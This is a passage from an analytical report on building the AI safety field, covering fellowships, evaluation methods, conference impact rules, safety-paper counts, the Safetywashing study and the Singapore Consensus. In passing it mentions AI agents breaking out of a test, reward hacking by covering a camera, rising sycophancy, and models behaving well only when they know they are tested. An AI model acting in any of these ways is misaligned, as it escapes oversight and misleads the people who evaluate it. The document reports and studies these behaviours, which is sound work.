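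Many people skip steps on the way to a job in AI safety, but it is hard to get hired without a reference. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who relied most on having worked with a candidate or on the word of a colleague they trusted. They have too few senior researchers to supervise beginners, so a bad hire does them a lot of harm. A fellowship gives an employer about three months of evidence on how someone works.

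Frontier developers also run fellowships, which let them observe potential recruits directly. Anthropic has a fellows programme, and OpenAI has opened applications for a 2026–27 safety fellowship, according to FoxxeLabs' *OpenAI Safety Fellowship 2026–2027 Opens Applications as AI Safety Research Becomes Mission-Critical*.

The table gives the intake of five programmes. ARENA's figure comes from *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), an audit of 17 programmes by an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety. The other figures come from the organisers.

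| Programme | What it offers | Intake | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | Free online courses | Over 10,000 people so far | 342 offers to 450 applicants in 2022 |
| Pathfinder | Money and mentors for organisers of student groups | Over 100 organisers a term | Unknown |
| ARENA | Engineering bootcamp | About 30 per cohort | Rejects most applicants |
| SPAR | Part-time mentored research | Over 500 in the latest round | 6,000 applicants, so just over 8% |
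| MATS | Full-time mentored research | About 120 in summer 2026 | About 2,200 applicants, so 5% to 6% |

Demand has grown quickly. Kairos, the organisation behind SPAR and Pathfinder, says that SPAR had 2,400 applicants only six months before it had 6,000. Some of the new applicants said they had become interested after the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test. MATS received 878 completed applications for its seventh cohort and 2,210 for its tenth, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*

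Costs vary even more than intake. MATS gives each fellow a stipend of $5,000 a month and a computing budget of $8,000 a month, as well as housing, meals and travel. Over ten weeks, the stipend and computing budget alone come to about $30,000. BlueDot's 2022 course cost £440 per student, so the same money would have paid for roughly 50 students.

Much of the money comes from a few donors. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy all fund MATS. Coefficient Giving used to fund most university safety groups itself, then handed that job to Kairos. Open Philanthropy's *Kairos Project AI Safety University Group Support* records an early grant of $886,285 to Kairos for this work. In 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $50 million to Kairos for two years. BlueDot Impact has raised $71 million in total.

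### More fellows than jobs

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* puts the field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025, with 600 in technical work and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. The same author had estimated 400 in 2022. He listed the organisations he could find, looked at their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety.

The estimate has errors in both directions. The technical list includes Apart Research twice, with 10 staff in one entry and 40 in the other. The estimate also counts 25 people at a Cambridge centre, though a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. But the method misses safety researchers in ordinary university departments, and one critic thought this undercount was the larger problem. The list has only 85 technical safety researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined,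 which seems low. Even so, Olson (2026) also arrived at a small number in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, writing that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026), about 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. The number of technical safety staff has grown by about 21% a year. If the whole field grew at that rate, it would add about 230 jobs a year, or one for every nine to eleven fellows. The real ratio is probably better, because some people complete two or three programmes, departing staff need replacing, and funding has risen sharply. Many fellows will still have to work outside the field.

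Żurek finds the worst shortages among grantmakers, experienced managers and senior researchers who can mentor others. Over 20 research fellowships have opened, but Kairos and Constellation argue that the field now has a greater shortage of generalists than of researchers. Another fellowship for junior researchers would do little to ease either shortage.

### What alumni do

MATS says 80% of the people who finished its programme before 2025 work on AI safety or security, and 10% have co-founded a start-up in the field. Its participants have co-written more than 200 papers. It also reports over 200 alumni at organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute and several non-profits. This total combines companies that build frontier systems with organisations that test or criticise them, so it doesn't show how many alumni joined a frontier developer or what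 they do there.

*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024), an older survey reported for MATS, found that 78% of 72 alumni from the program's first four cohorts were doing alignment or control research. Those 72 were 46% of the alumni, so there were about 157 in total. The share among all of them could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others did such work, to 90%, if they all did.

Jobs at frontier developers seem to have been hard to get. In spring 2024, some MATS fellows stayed on for an extension after the main programme. MATS later reported that within five months, 61% of them were working full-time on AI safety, a third were doing independent research and 17% had not found a job. (These percentages fit a group of 18.) Most had hoped to join a frontier developer, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded.

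Other programmes publish less. LASR Labs, a London research programme, says that 90% of its alumni went on to work in AI safety or security, but Thomas-Walters found this figure only in recruitment posts. BlueDot has said that a quarter of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, without defining the term. Kairos used an AI agent to search for former participants, checked the results by hand and found about 80 in full-time jobs at core safety organisations. It doesn't say how many participants it searched for.

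Of the 342 students on BlueDot's 2022 alignment course, 18 already worked on AI safety when they were admitted. About two years later, 123 did. Of the additional 105, 85 had written in their applications that they wanted to enter the field. The organisers thought that most of the other 20 would not have entered it without the course. The whole course cost about £150,000, which is about £1,400 per person if all 105 are counted, or £7,500 if only the 20 are.

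### Whether the programmes made the difference

BlueDot's organisers at least tried to separate the people they had recruited from those who were coming anyway. Thomas-Walters audited 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims.

The selection effect could be very large. Thomas-Walters points out that 30% of MATS alumni would have taken part without a stipend, and people that determined might well have entered the field another way. A selective fellowship picks those most likely to succeed, so we would expect a high success rate even if the fellowship taught them nothing.

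Programmes usually estimate their effect by asking alumni what would have happened otherwise. In the 2024 MATS survey, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. MATS reported the two answers as one figure, although "possibly" is a much weaker claim than "probably". Alumni may also find it hard to judge what they would have done without the programme. In a later survey, MATS asked how the programme had helped. Respondents most often mentioned research or technical skill (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). The last three help someone win a job that another good candidate might otherwise have got.

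For each placement, Thomas-Walters asks whether the person would have got the job anyway and whether the employer would have found someone equally good. Only employers can answer the second question, and none of the 17 programmes had published anything on it.

#### Comparing fellows with people who just missed out

Most selective programmes score their applicants, so they could compare those who barely got in with those who narrowly missed out. Thomas-Walters proposes looking up where both groups work 18 months later, which wouldn't require a survey because most careers are visible online.

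The comparison is fair only if the two groups are about equally promising, and there is some evidence that they are. In an unsigned and apparently internal analysis, MATS (2026) found that application data explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. Scores on a coding test helped predict who got in, but had almost no relation to those ratings. MATS could check this only for the people it admitted, who are more alike than applicants as a whole, so the scores may be more predictive across the full pool.

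However, rejected applicants can still end up doing a fellowship. In summer 2026, 26% of MATS applicants had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, and other rejected applicants presumably joined a rival programme. Comparing accepted and rejected applicants would therefore measure how much better MATS is than the next-best option, which is less than the effect of having fellowships at all.

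The groups are also small. With 60 people in each, a simple comparison would reliably detect a difference in employment only if it were at least about 25 percentage points. Pooling ten such programmes would lower that minimum to about 8 points.

Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that his programme mainly aims to get strong people into safety careers sooner. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said it had brought their publication forward by more than six months and 14% by one to six months. He also opposed another commenter's suggestion to choose fellows by lottery, because mentors volunteer their time and insist on choosing whom they teach, and because he thinks AGI is only a few years away. These are reasonable objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to looking up past applicants, which would take no place from anyone. It could also measure speed, by comparing how long each group took to find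 a first job in the field.

An organiser at ML4Good objected that comparing borderline applicants would not measure a camp's effect on its best participants. He runs each camp mainly for the best three of about 15, whom he expects to achieve more than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both could be right, because a camp that brings an outstanding researcher into the field a year earlier may be worth its cost even if she would have arrived eventually.

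### A cost-effectiveness model from 2023

Without comparison groups, funders have had to guess how much difference a programme makes. The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* put such guesses into an explicit model in 2023. Its unit is the quality-adjusted research year. One unit is a year of present-day work by an average research scientist at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models withstand inputs designed to fool them). For each participant, the model computes

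research years = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt,

where the integral covers the next 60 years. Scientist-equivalence is the value of someone's working hour relative to a research scientist's. The benefit of a programme is the total with it minus the total without it.

The Center's simplest example is a programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, with a career that begins two years after the programme starts and lasts 58 years, until retirement. The example assumes that the programme shifts their research from irrelevant topics to relevant ones. The benefit is 10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 research years, or 58 per million dollars.

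The Center then added more realistic assumptions for four programmes. Atlas was a ten-day fellowship for high-school students. The safety course was the Center's own summer course for undergraduates, and the stipends paid undergraduates to do safety research. The table shows research years per million dollars after each step.

| Assumptions included so far | Atlas | Safety course | Student group | Stipends |
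|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 15 | 190 | 520 | 560 |
| Chance of becoming a researcher, and in what role | 39 | 270 | 470 | 2,600 |
| Ability, and relevance of the research | 340 | 1,000 | 2,800 | 18,000 |
| Productivity, leaving AI, and time discount | 4.7 | 19 | 140 | 340 |

The last step cuts every estimate by a factor of 20 or more, and the time discount has an especially large effect. The Center treated research as losing 20% of its value for each year of delay, since early work can shape a young field. In the simple example, that discount reduces 58 years of research to the equivalent of 2.9 years. A 10% discount would reduce it to 7.7 years, and a 30% discount to 1.4. Changing the discount mostly doesn't affect how the programmes rank, except for the student group, which includes doctoral students who will start research soon. That group ranks first if the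 discount is very high and joint last if it is very low.

The plausible weights for relevance span an even wider range. The Center gave some topics ten times the weight of adversarial robustness and others none, and it acknowledged that two plausible sets of weights could change the result a thousandfold. The result also depends on what participants would have done without the programme. The simple example assumes that none of them would have done relevant research. If 20 in 105 people owed their change of direction to the programme, as BlueDot's organisers judged for their course, the result would fall from 58 to about 11.

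The model therefore depends most on a quantity that nobody has measured. The Center acknowledged that most of its inputs were first guesses made after a short moment of thought. Its numbers are a poor guide to which programme to fund, but they show which facts a funder should pay to find out.

In its model, the Center valued an engineer's hour at a tenth of a scientist's and a professor's at ten times a scientist's. A student group that sent ten well-informed engineers to teams training frontier models would therefore get the same credit as one that produced a single scientist, even if the engineers changed how those models were trained.

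### The objection that field-building supplies capability work

Critics worry that field-building, though meant to make AI development safer, also speeds it up. A fellowship that teaches people to run experiments on language models makes them more useful to any AI company. In 2026, MATS scored applicants to its empirical track 50% on research skills, 35% on technical execution and 15% on soft skills. Teams that make models more capable want much the same abilities. A fellow whose mentor works at a frontier developer also gains a contact there.

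Safety research can have the same effect even when everyone involved stays in a safety job. Training on human ratings began partly as alignment research, and it also made language models much easier to sell. One commenter on Thomas-Walters's audit noted that people in the field still seriously disagree about whether this training method has been good or bad for safety.

Alumni data somewhat support the first worry, though the numbers are small. In the 2024 MATS survey, three alumni described themselves as working on AI capabilities. Two worked on pretraining at Anthropic, one of them on alignment as well, and the third was at an incubator for start-ups that aim to improve safety. Two of the three answered too late to be counted among the 72, so the share was between 1% and 4% of those who replied. More than half of the alumni had not replied, and someone who had left safety for a better-paid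 capabilities job may have been less likely to reply. The survey also recorded only current jobs, so it would miss a person who joined a safety team and moved to another team two years later.

Defenders can reply that these few people add little to a field as large as AI development. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counted about 1.6 million US job postings for AI development between 2010 and early 2026, whereas the technical safety field had about 600 people. One more researcher therefore adds proportionally far more to safety than to AI development. This argument is weaker for pretraining at a frontier developer, where teams are much smaller and one excellent researcher may make a noticeable difference.

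Another reply is that anyone good enough for Anthropic's pretraining team would have got a similar job without MATS. This is plausible, but alumni who went into safety might also have got their jobs without MATS, so a programme that makes this argument has to apply it to both groups.

An informed person on a pretraining team could be the best result a fellowship can have for spreading safety research, because that team makes many of the decisions the research is supposed to influence. It is unknown whether the two Anthropic alumni have influenced any of those decisions, and Coxon's resignation from a similar job suggests that understanding the risks may not be enough.

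### Whether the knowledge reaches other researchers

Several features of field-building keep safety knowledge within a small community. Bootcamps prefer people who have taken a course, and employers trust references from people they know. In MATS's analysis of its applicants, references from people at safety organisations were a stronger signal than any other kind. Żurek says that generalists have few programmes of their own and probably have the best chance of finding a job through personal connections. Kairos is building a shared database of participants and applicants, which should help employers find good people. However, it will mostly list people the community has already met.

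The hiring managers MATS interviewed described a similar division inside frontier developers. Safety researchers try out new methods, while other engineers build them into production models without making the models worse at coding or following instructions. Companies mostly fill the production jobs with their existing engineers, who already know the systems. Fellowships therefore tend to prepare people for research jobs, and the engineers who decide how a method works in practice may never have attended one.

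Fellows' papers circulate more widely, and MATS counts over 12,300 citations. But that total doesn't separate citations by other safety researchers from citations by engineers who had never thought about the subject. In Field's survey, 58% of respondents had at most heard of scalable oversight, although fellowships had been training people in such topics for several years. Without the fellowships, the figure might have been higher.

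Courses and student groups probably reach more outsiders than fellowships do, because most of their participants stay in other careers. Of the 342 people on BlueDot's 2022 course, 219 were not working full-time on AI safety two years later. Some may now build AI products and test them more carefully because of what they learned. BlueDot looked for signs of work on safety, so a software engineer who added one good test to her company's release process would not have appeared in its results. Kairos likewise counted only full-time jobs at organisations whose mission it considered aligned with safety.

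These measures can encourage programmes to move informed people out of jobs where they could use their knowledge. Kairos reports that participants have left well-paid jobs in other industries to retrain. If a participant leaves a frontier developer for a safety non-profit, the field gains a researcher, but the developer loses someone who might have questioned a training plan. Programmes could ask alumni in ordinary AI jobs what they have done differently at work, and offer evening courses to engineers who intend to stay in their jobs.

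Some of the managers MATS interviewed also wanted fellows to practise on large production codebases, where they would have to coordinate changes with other engineers. That experience would help safety researchers move into the teams that build and train models, but it would also make them more attractive recruits for capability work.

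## Conferences, publication rules and shared research agendas

Fellowships mostly train people who have already decided to work on safety. Conferences also reach researchers who have no such plan, because careers in AI depend heavily on publishing at a few annual meetings. The three main ones for machine learning are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They accept between 20% and 30% of submissions, according to *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, an online analysis of their papers since 2019. Authors therefore have good reason to care about what reviewers reward.

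### How a conference rewards research

At NeurIPS, volunteer reviewers assess each paper, and a more senior researcher, the area chair, recommends whether to accept it. The organisers influence these judgments through their instructions. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook lets authors label a paper as one of five types and gives reviewers separate guidance for each. One type is negative results, which suits safety research because somebody has to establish when a promising method fails, though NeurIPS warns that it expects a high standard from these papers. For papers that start from a practical problem, it tells reviewers that new ideas may be especially valuable if they are simple to apply.

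Workshops are smaller meetings held alongside a conference, where a new subject can find an audience before it can persuade general reviewers. NeurIPS lets authors present work at most workshops and submit it to the main conference later. Younger researchers can see from prizes and citations which work their field admires. Lists of open problems and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems) give them something to work on next.

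### Early meetings and a list of problems

The Future of Life Institute organised two meetings that brought safety to the attention of mainstream researchers. The first, in Puerto Rico in January 2015, produced the open letter on robust and beneficial AI. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research, and that summer it chose 37 projects to fund. The second, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, produced 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants. Well-known signatories probably eased the worry about respectability that Nilsson had described, and the grants let academics spend time on the subject.

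A doctoral student still needed a problem that could lead to a paper. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described five in 2016, using a cleaning robot as the example:

- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because going round it would take longer.
- **Reward hacking:** its reward depends on seeing no mess, so it covers its camera.
- **Scalable oversight:** its owner has no time to judge every object it might throw away, so it has to learn from occasional checks.
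- **Safe exploration:** it should experiment with ways of mopping, but never by putting a wet mop in a socket.
- **Distributional shift:** habits it learned on a factory floor may be dangerous in an office.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit the paper with turning philosophers' worries about very advanced AI into a technical agenda. OpenAI's Safety Gym, for instance, tests safe exploration, one of the problems on that agenda.

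The main conferences changed little over the next few years. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found only 9 safety papers among the 2,701 that the three conferences accepted in 2019. It searched for work on frontier AI and misalignment, so it may have missed robustness papers that the list inspired. The list may also have influenced companies more than conferences, since several of its authors later led safety work at frontier developers.

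Safety researchers now have their own venues. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence added a special track on alignment to its 2025 conference, and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its first conference in Paris that February. A special track has reviewers who know the subject, but other researchers can easily ignore it. A safety paper in an ordinary session on language models is more likely to reach someone who wasn't looking for it.

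### The NeurIPS broader-impact statement

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a broader impact statement covering its good and bad consequences for society. This is the closest thing to a natural experiment on publication rules, because the requirement applied to enthusiasts and sceptics alike, but that also means there was no comparison group.

The NeurIPS broader impact statement did not count towards the page limit, and authors who foresaw no consequences could say so in a sentence. NeurIPS told authors it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but the call for papers also said it might reject work on ethical grounds. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that this left the statement's role unclear.

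#### What authors wrote

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. Half were no longer than 138 words, and the shortest was "Not applicable". About 10% of authors opted out in this way, mostly in the more mathematical subjects.

| Subject area | Opted out | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimisation | 24% | 118 |
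| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 10% | 169 |

Authors wrote more about benefits than harms. Synonyms of "positive" appeared an average of 4.6 times per statement, and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure. An author who mentions a use in healthcare, for example, may intend it as a benefit without using a positive word.

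Nanayakkara and colleagues read a random sample of 300 statements and grouped them by subject. Bias came up in 24%, robustness or reliability in 21% and privacy in 19%. About 21% suggested some way to use AI more safely or effectively, such as checking that a method's assumptions hold. None of the groups concerned AI systems that pursue the wrong goals or escape human oversight. The researchers based the groups on what the statements said, so few authors can have raised these risks. When asked a general question about society, AI researchers seem to write about harms they already know. This matches the surveys in which they worried more about misinformation than about badly set goals.

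The longest statement, at 4,337 words, came from a frontier developer, OpenAI, in its paper on the language model GPT-3. The statement discussed misuse, fairness and energy use, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on this analysis. The paper won one of the conference's best paper awards. The page exemption allowed a team with specialist staff to write a serious assessment, but most authors had no such staff and little reason to write more than a paragraph.

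#### What authors thought of the rule

*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers online, 74% of whom had submitted a paper that year. The vast majority of those who had submitted spent less than two hours on the broader impact statement. More than 75% believed that the organisers had not considered the statements at all, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would assess them. One researcher compared writing the statement to writing fiction.

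Others valued having to think about the effects of their work, and 92% of respondents said that examples would have helped. The sample is small, and people with strong feelings about the rule may have been more likely to respond. But the results fit the short statements that Ashurst and colleagues found, since authors who expect nobody to read a statement have little reason to take time from their research to write it.

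None of these studies shows whether the rule changed any research. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite another study that found influential machine-learning papers hardly ever discussed harm to society, so the rule probably made authors write about something they usually leave out. Most seem to have written the statement when the project was nearly finished, partly because NeurIPS announced the rule too late for them to write it earlier. By then, they couldn't easily choose a safer design. A funder could ask for the same statement in a grant application, before the work begins.

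#### The rule since 2021

NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after a year. Its 2021 organisers said authors wanted more guidance and flexibility, and introduced a responsible research checklist that asked whether the paper discussed any potential negative impacts. The discussion now counted towards the page limit, though authors got an extra page for this and other new requirements. By 2024 the question covered both positive and negative impacts, as *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) records. Authors who answered "no" or "not applicable" had to explain why.

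The NeurIPS checklist is still compulsory in 2026. Authors do not need a section on broader impacts, but NeurIPS tells them to consider possible harms and lets them discuss these anywhere in the paper, within the page limit. The instructions were the same in the previous year (NeurIPS, 2025). Answering "no" to a checklist question is usually not a reason for rejection, and NeurIPS asks reviewers to reward authors who are open about harms. This avoids encouraging authors to hide problems, but it also means they face no penalty for careless answers.

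Reviewers can flag a paper that may break the conference's code of ethics. An ethics committee then comments on the paper but cannot reject it. The programme chairs can, but they reserve that power for extreme cases. The code asks researchers to consider misuse, accidents, surveillance, deception and several other harms. It doesn't mention misalignment, although an author could discuss it under side effects or accidents.

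Other conferences, including ICML and the main ones on computer vision and language processing, have adopted similar rules, according to *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative Societal Impact of Their Work* (2024). The language-processing conferences went further in 2025 by publishing completed checklists with accepted papers (ACL Rolling Review, *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025). Authors may answer more carefully if they know that colleagues can read their answers. These rules have less effect on frontier developers, whose staff publish less and less at conferences.

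### How much AI research concerns safety

The share of safety papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR has risen sharply since the early statements. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify 55,794 accepted papers from their titles and abstracts.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
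| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (before NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The steepest rise came between 2023 and 2024, soon after chatbots became popular products. Training a chatbot to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests became ordinary engineering, and the study counts much of that work as safety. Some authors may also have started calling familiar work "safety" because the word had become fashionable.

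Most of the growth came from outside the established safety community. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the study's list. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 safety papers with available text did. The study probably misses about 10% of affiliations, far too few to explain the change. This is better evidence that safety has become a normal subject for AI researchers than any fellowship's alumni figures, though it measures what researchers publish, not how they train models.

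The growth is also uneven. Interpretability accounts for 657 of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019, and alignment training for 457. Only 55 concern dangerous-capability testing, and nine concern control, which means limiting the damage an AI system could do even if it tried to cause harm. The study leaves out preprints and company reports, where much of this newer work appears.

#### Why other counts differ

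The share of AI research that is about safety depends on which papers a study counts as safety and which it compares them with. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counts work on ordinary reliability as safety and covers only generative AI. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) reports a Georgetown University count of AI papers of every kind. Roytburg and Miller selected papers from 12 conferences by searching for keywords and having a language model check the matches. Several of the percentages below were calculated by dividing the published counts.

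| Study | Papers searched | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgetown, via DailyAI | All AI papers, 2017–2022 | Safety, broadly | About 2% |
| Roytburg and Miller | 12 conferences, 2020–2025 | Safety, including papers that also cover ethics | 3.4% |
| Roytburg and Miller | 12 conferences, 2020–2025 | Safety or ethics | 6.3% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 3 conferences, 2026 so far | Frontier AI and misalignment | 8.3% |
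| Strauss and colleagues | Generative-AI papers, January 2020 to March 2025 | Safety and reliability | 12.5% |

Much of the disagreement between the estimates comes from the dates they cover. Over 2020–2025, *How much of ML research is about AI safety* gives a safety share of 3.2%, close to Roytburg and Miller's 3.4%. The two studies behind the 2% and 12.5% figures mostly counted different things, so the gap between those figures does not mean that safety research grew sixfold.

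### The divide between safety and ethics

Baum hoped that researchers who learned to care about present harms would come to worry about long-term ones. If many had done so, we would expect safety and ethics researchers to work together often. Roytburg and Miller tested this with 6,442 safety and ethics papers, linking authors who had written a paper together. They left out anyone with only one paper, which reduced the network to 4,564 people.

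Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations joined two people from the same field. The two fields are of similar size, so random pairing would give about 50%. Only 5% of papers provide more than 85% of the links between the fields. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within a field rose to 89.7%.

The divide may be less sharp than these figures suggest. By the study's keywords, 51% of the authors in the network had touched on both safety and ethics. The published percentages for the whole network and for each field are exactly consistent if every author is counted in only one field. So Roytburg and Miller must have either left the mixed authors out of this calculation or assigned each one to a field. Leaving them out would have removed the people most likely to connect the two fields.

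Roytburg and Miller trace the divide to two complaints. Ethics researchers argue that speculation about extinction takes money and attention from people whom AI already harms. Some engineers reply that demands for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a model. Yet the fields share several technical problems. For example, ethics researchers want people to understand the decisions that affect them, and interpretability researchers want to see how a model reaches its decisions.

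Co-authorship is a strict test of contact, because a researcher can read and use a method without ever working with its inventor. Citations would be a better measure of exposure, but Roytburg and Miller avoided them because they are noisy, since authors also cite papers to criticise them or out of habit. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* suggests citation networks as future work. The most useful citation study for policy would count how often papers on training more capable models cite safety research, and check whether they adopt its methods.

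### Safetywashing

As safety gains status, researchers and companies have more reason to call ordinary work safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything beyond how capable a model is. If a benchmark score rises whenever a developer trains a larger model, the developer can present that model as progress on safety without having done any safety research.

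1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as mathematics and reading tests, and put every benchmark on a common scale.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation and gave each model a single capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed (Spearman's correlation).

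A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions on long texts, for oversight research | 88.8% |
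| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful or power-seeking behaviour in games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's view | −66.8% |

Scores on tests of what models know about ethics mostly rose with capability, while scores on two tests of how models behave did not. Larger models are better at recognising that flattery is wrong, yet they flatter more. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this distinction between knowledge and behaviour without measuring the correlation with capability, and recommend reporting that correlation for every new safety benchmark.

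Their analysis of calibration shows how the Brier score, a respected measure, can mislead. A forecaster is calibrated if things she calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Suppose one forecaster always says 50% and is right half the time, and another always says 90% and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between forecast and outcome, is 0.25 for the first and 0.09 for the second, where lower is better. The second scores better because she knows more. Among chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a purer measure of calibration error had only a 20.1% correlation.

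#### Limits of the test

The correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 26 models, some of them closely related. If all 26 were tested on Discrim-Eval and were independent, the 95% confidence interval around its 33.2% correlation would run from about −6% to 64%, so the benchmark might not belong in the "low" group. The interval for MT-Bench runs from roughly 57% to 90%, so that result is more secure.

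A property can also be important even if the correlation is high. People are safer if a medical chatbot repeats fewer misconceptions, whatever caused the improvement. The correlation suggests that developers will probably make this improvement anyway, so scarce safety researchers may achieve more by working on other problems.

The argument is weaker for scalable oversight. Researchers use QuALITY to test whether a person or a weak model can judge a stronger model's answers. Success depends on how much the oversight method helps the judge, but Ren and colleagues measured how well models answered the questions unaided. They acknowledge that oversight methods might solve distinct safety problems, but argue that current tests do not separate these problems from general ability. A developer could answer this objection by holding the model fixed and reporting results with and without the method.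 Similarly, the Brier score can fairly compare two calibration techniques on a single model.

Warnings from a benchmark's creators may not prevent its misuse. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes easier questions with clear answers as a check on the ambiguous ones. According to Ren and colleagues, scores on the easier questions had a 76.8% correlation with capability, yet Google DeepMind reported them as a safety result. Reviewers could reduce such misuse by asking for a benchmark's correlation with capability whenever a paper claims progress on safety.

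### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025 more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for technical safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) combined their comments with the International AI Safety Report and existing agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It grouped the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release.

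The group met again in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) added a fourth area, society's ability to withstand AI failures and misuse, because incidents were increasing despite attempts to prevent them. It also prioritized tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. A model that behaves well only during tests would score well on a safety benchmark for an even worse reason than the one Ren and colleagues identified.

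Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei contributed to the 2026 edition. Their participation shows that somebody at each company knows the agenda and probably accepts much of it, but it is poor evidence that the companies have used it. The first edition drew on developers' own plans, so a company that works on the agenda's priorities may be doing what it already intended. A better test would identify priorities that appeared in no developer's plan before April 2025, then check whether developers later hired people to work on them or published research about them.

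Developers without large safety teams may gain more from the companion report on AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf). It sets out ten principles, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it, and describes how leading developers apply them. A newcomer could copy these practices without attending either meeting.

Casper and colleagues think better research is not enough. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to adopt them. In child protection, for example, they consider the science fairly mature and think the main obstacles are a lack of common standards, limited adoption, and safeguards that users can easily remove.

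## Open letters, expert reports and public campaigns

The Singapore meetings brought together specialists who mostly knew the safety literature already. Open letters, expert reports and campaigns address far more people, and their organisers hope that some of the attention will reach the groups that train frontier models. It could do so by four paths:

- Researchers see that people they admire share a concern, so they can raise it without losing respect.
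- Employees agree on a common position, which a company's leaders cannot dismiss as one person's complaint.
- Job applicants prefer companies known for taking care, so companies compete for that reputation.
- Politicians and customers take up the warning and press developers to respond.

A public letter can lead people to speak up by showing them how many colleagues agree, even if it changes nobody's mind. Suppose that 60 of the 100 engineers in a department think their company tests its models too little. Each would say so if she thought at least 30 colleagues agreed, but each guesses that only ten do, so all 60 keep quiet. If 40 of them sign a public letter, everyone can count the names, and all 60 have reason to speak up. The letter has created common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows a fact and knows that the others know it too. The computing students surveyed by Abdalla and colleagues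 similarly underestimated each other's concerns. Getting the 40 signatures is hard because signing is itself a way of speaking up. Organisers can make it easier by publishing all the names at once or by letting people sign anonymously.

### The two statements of 2023

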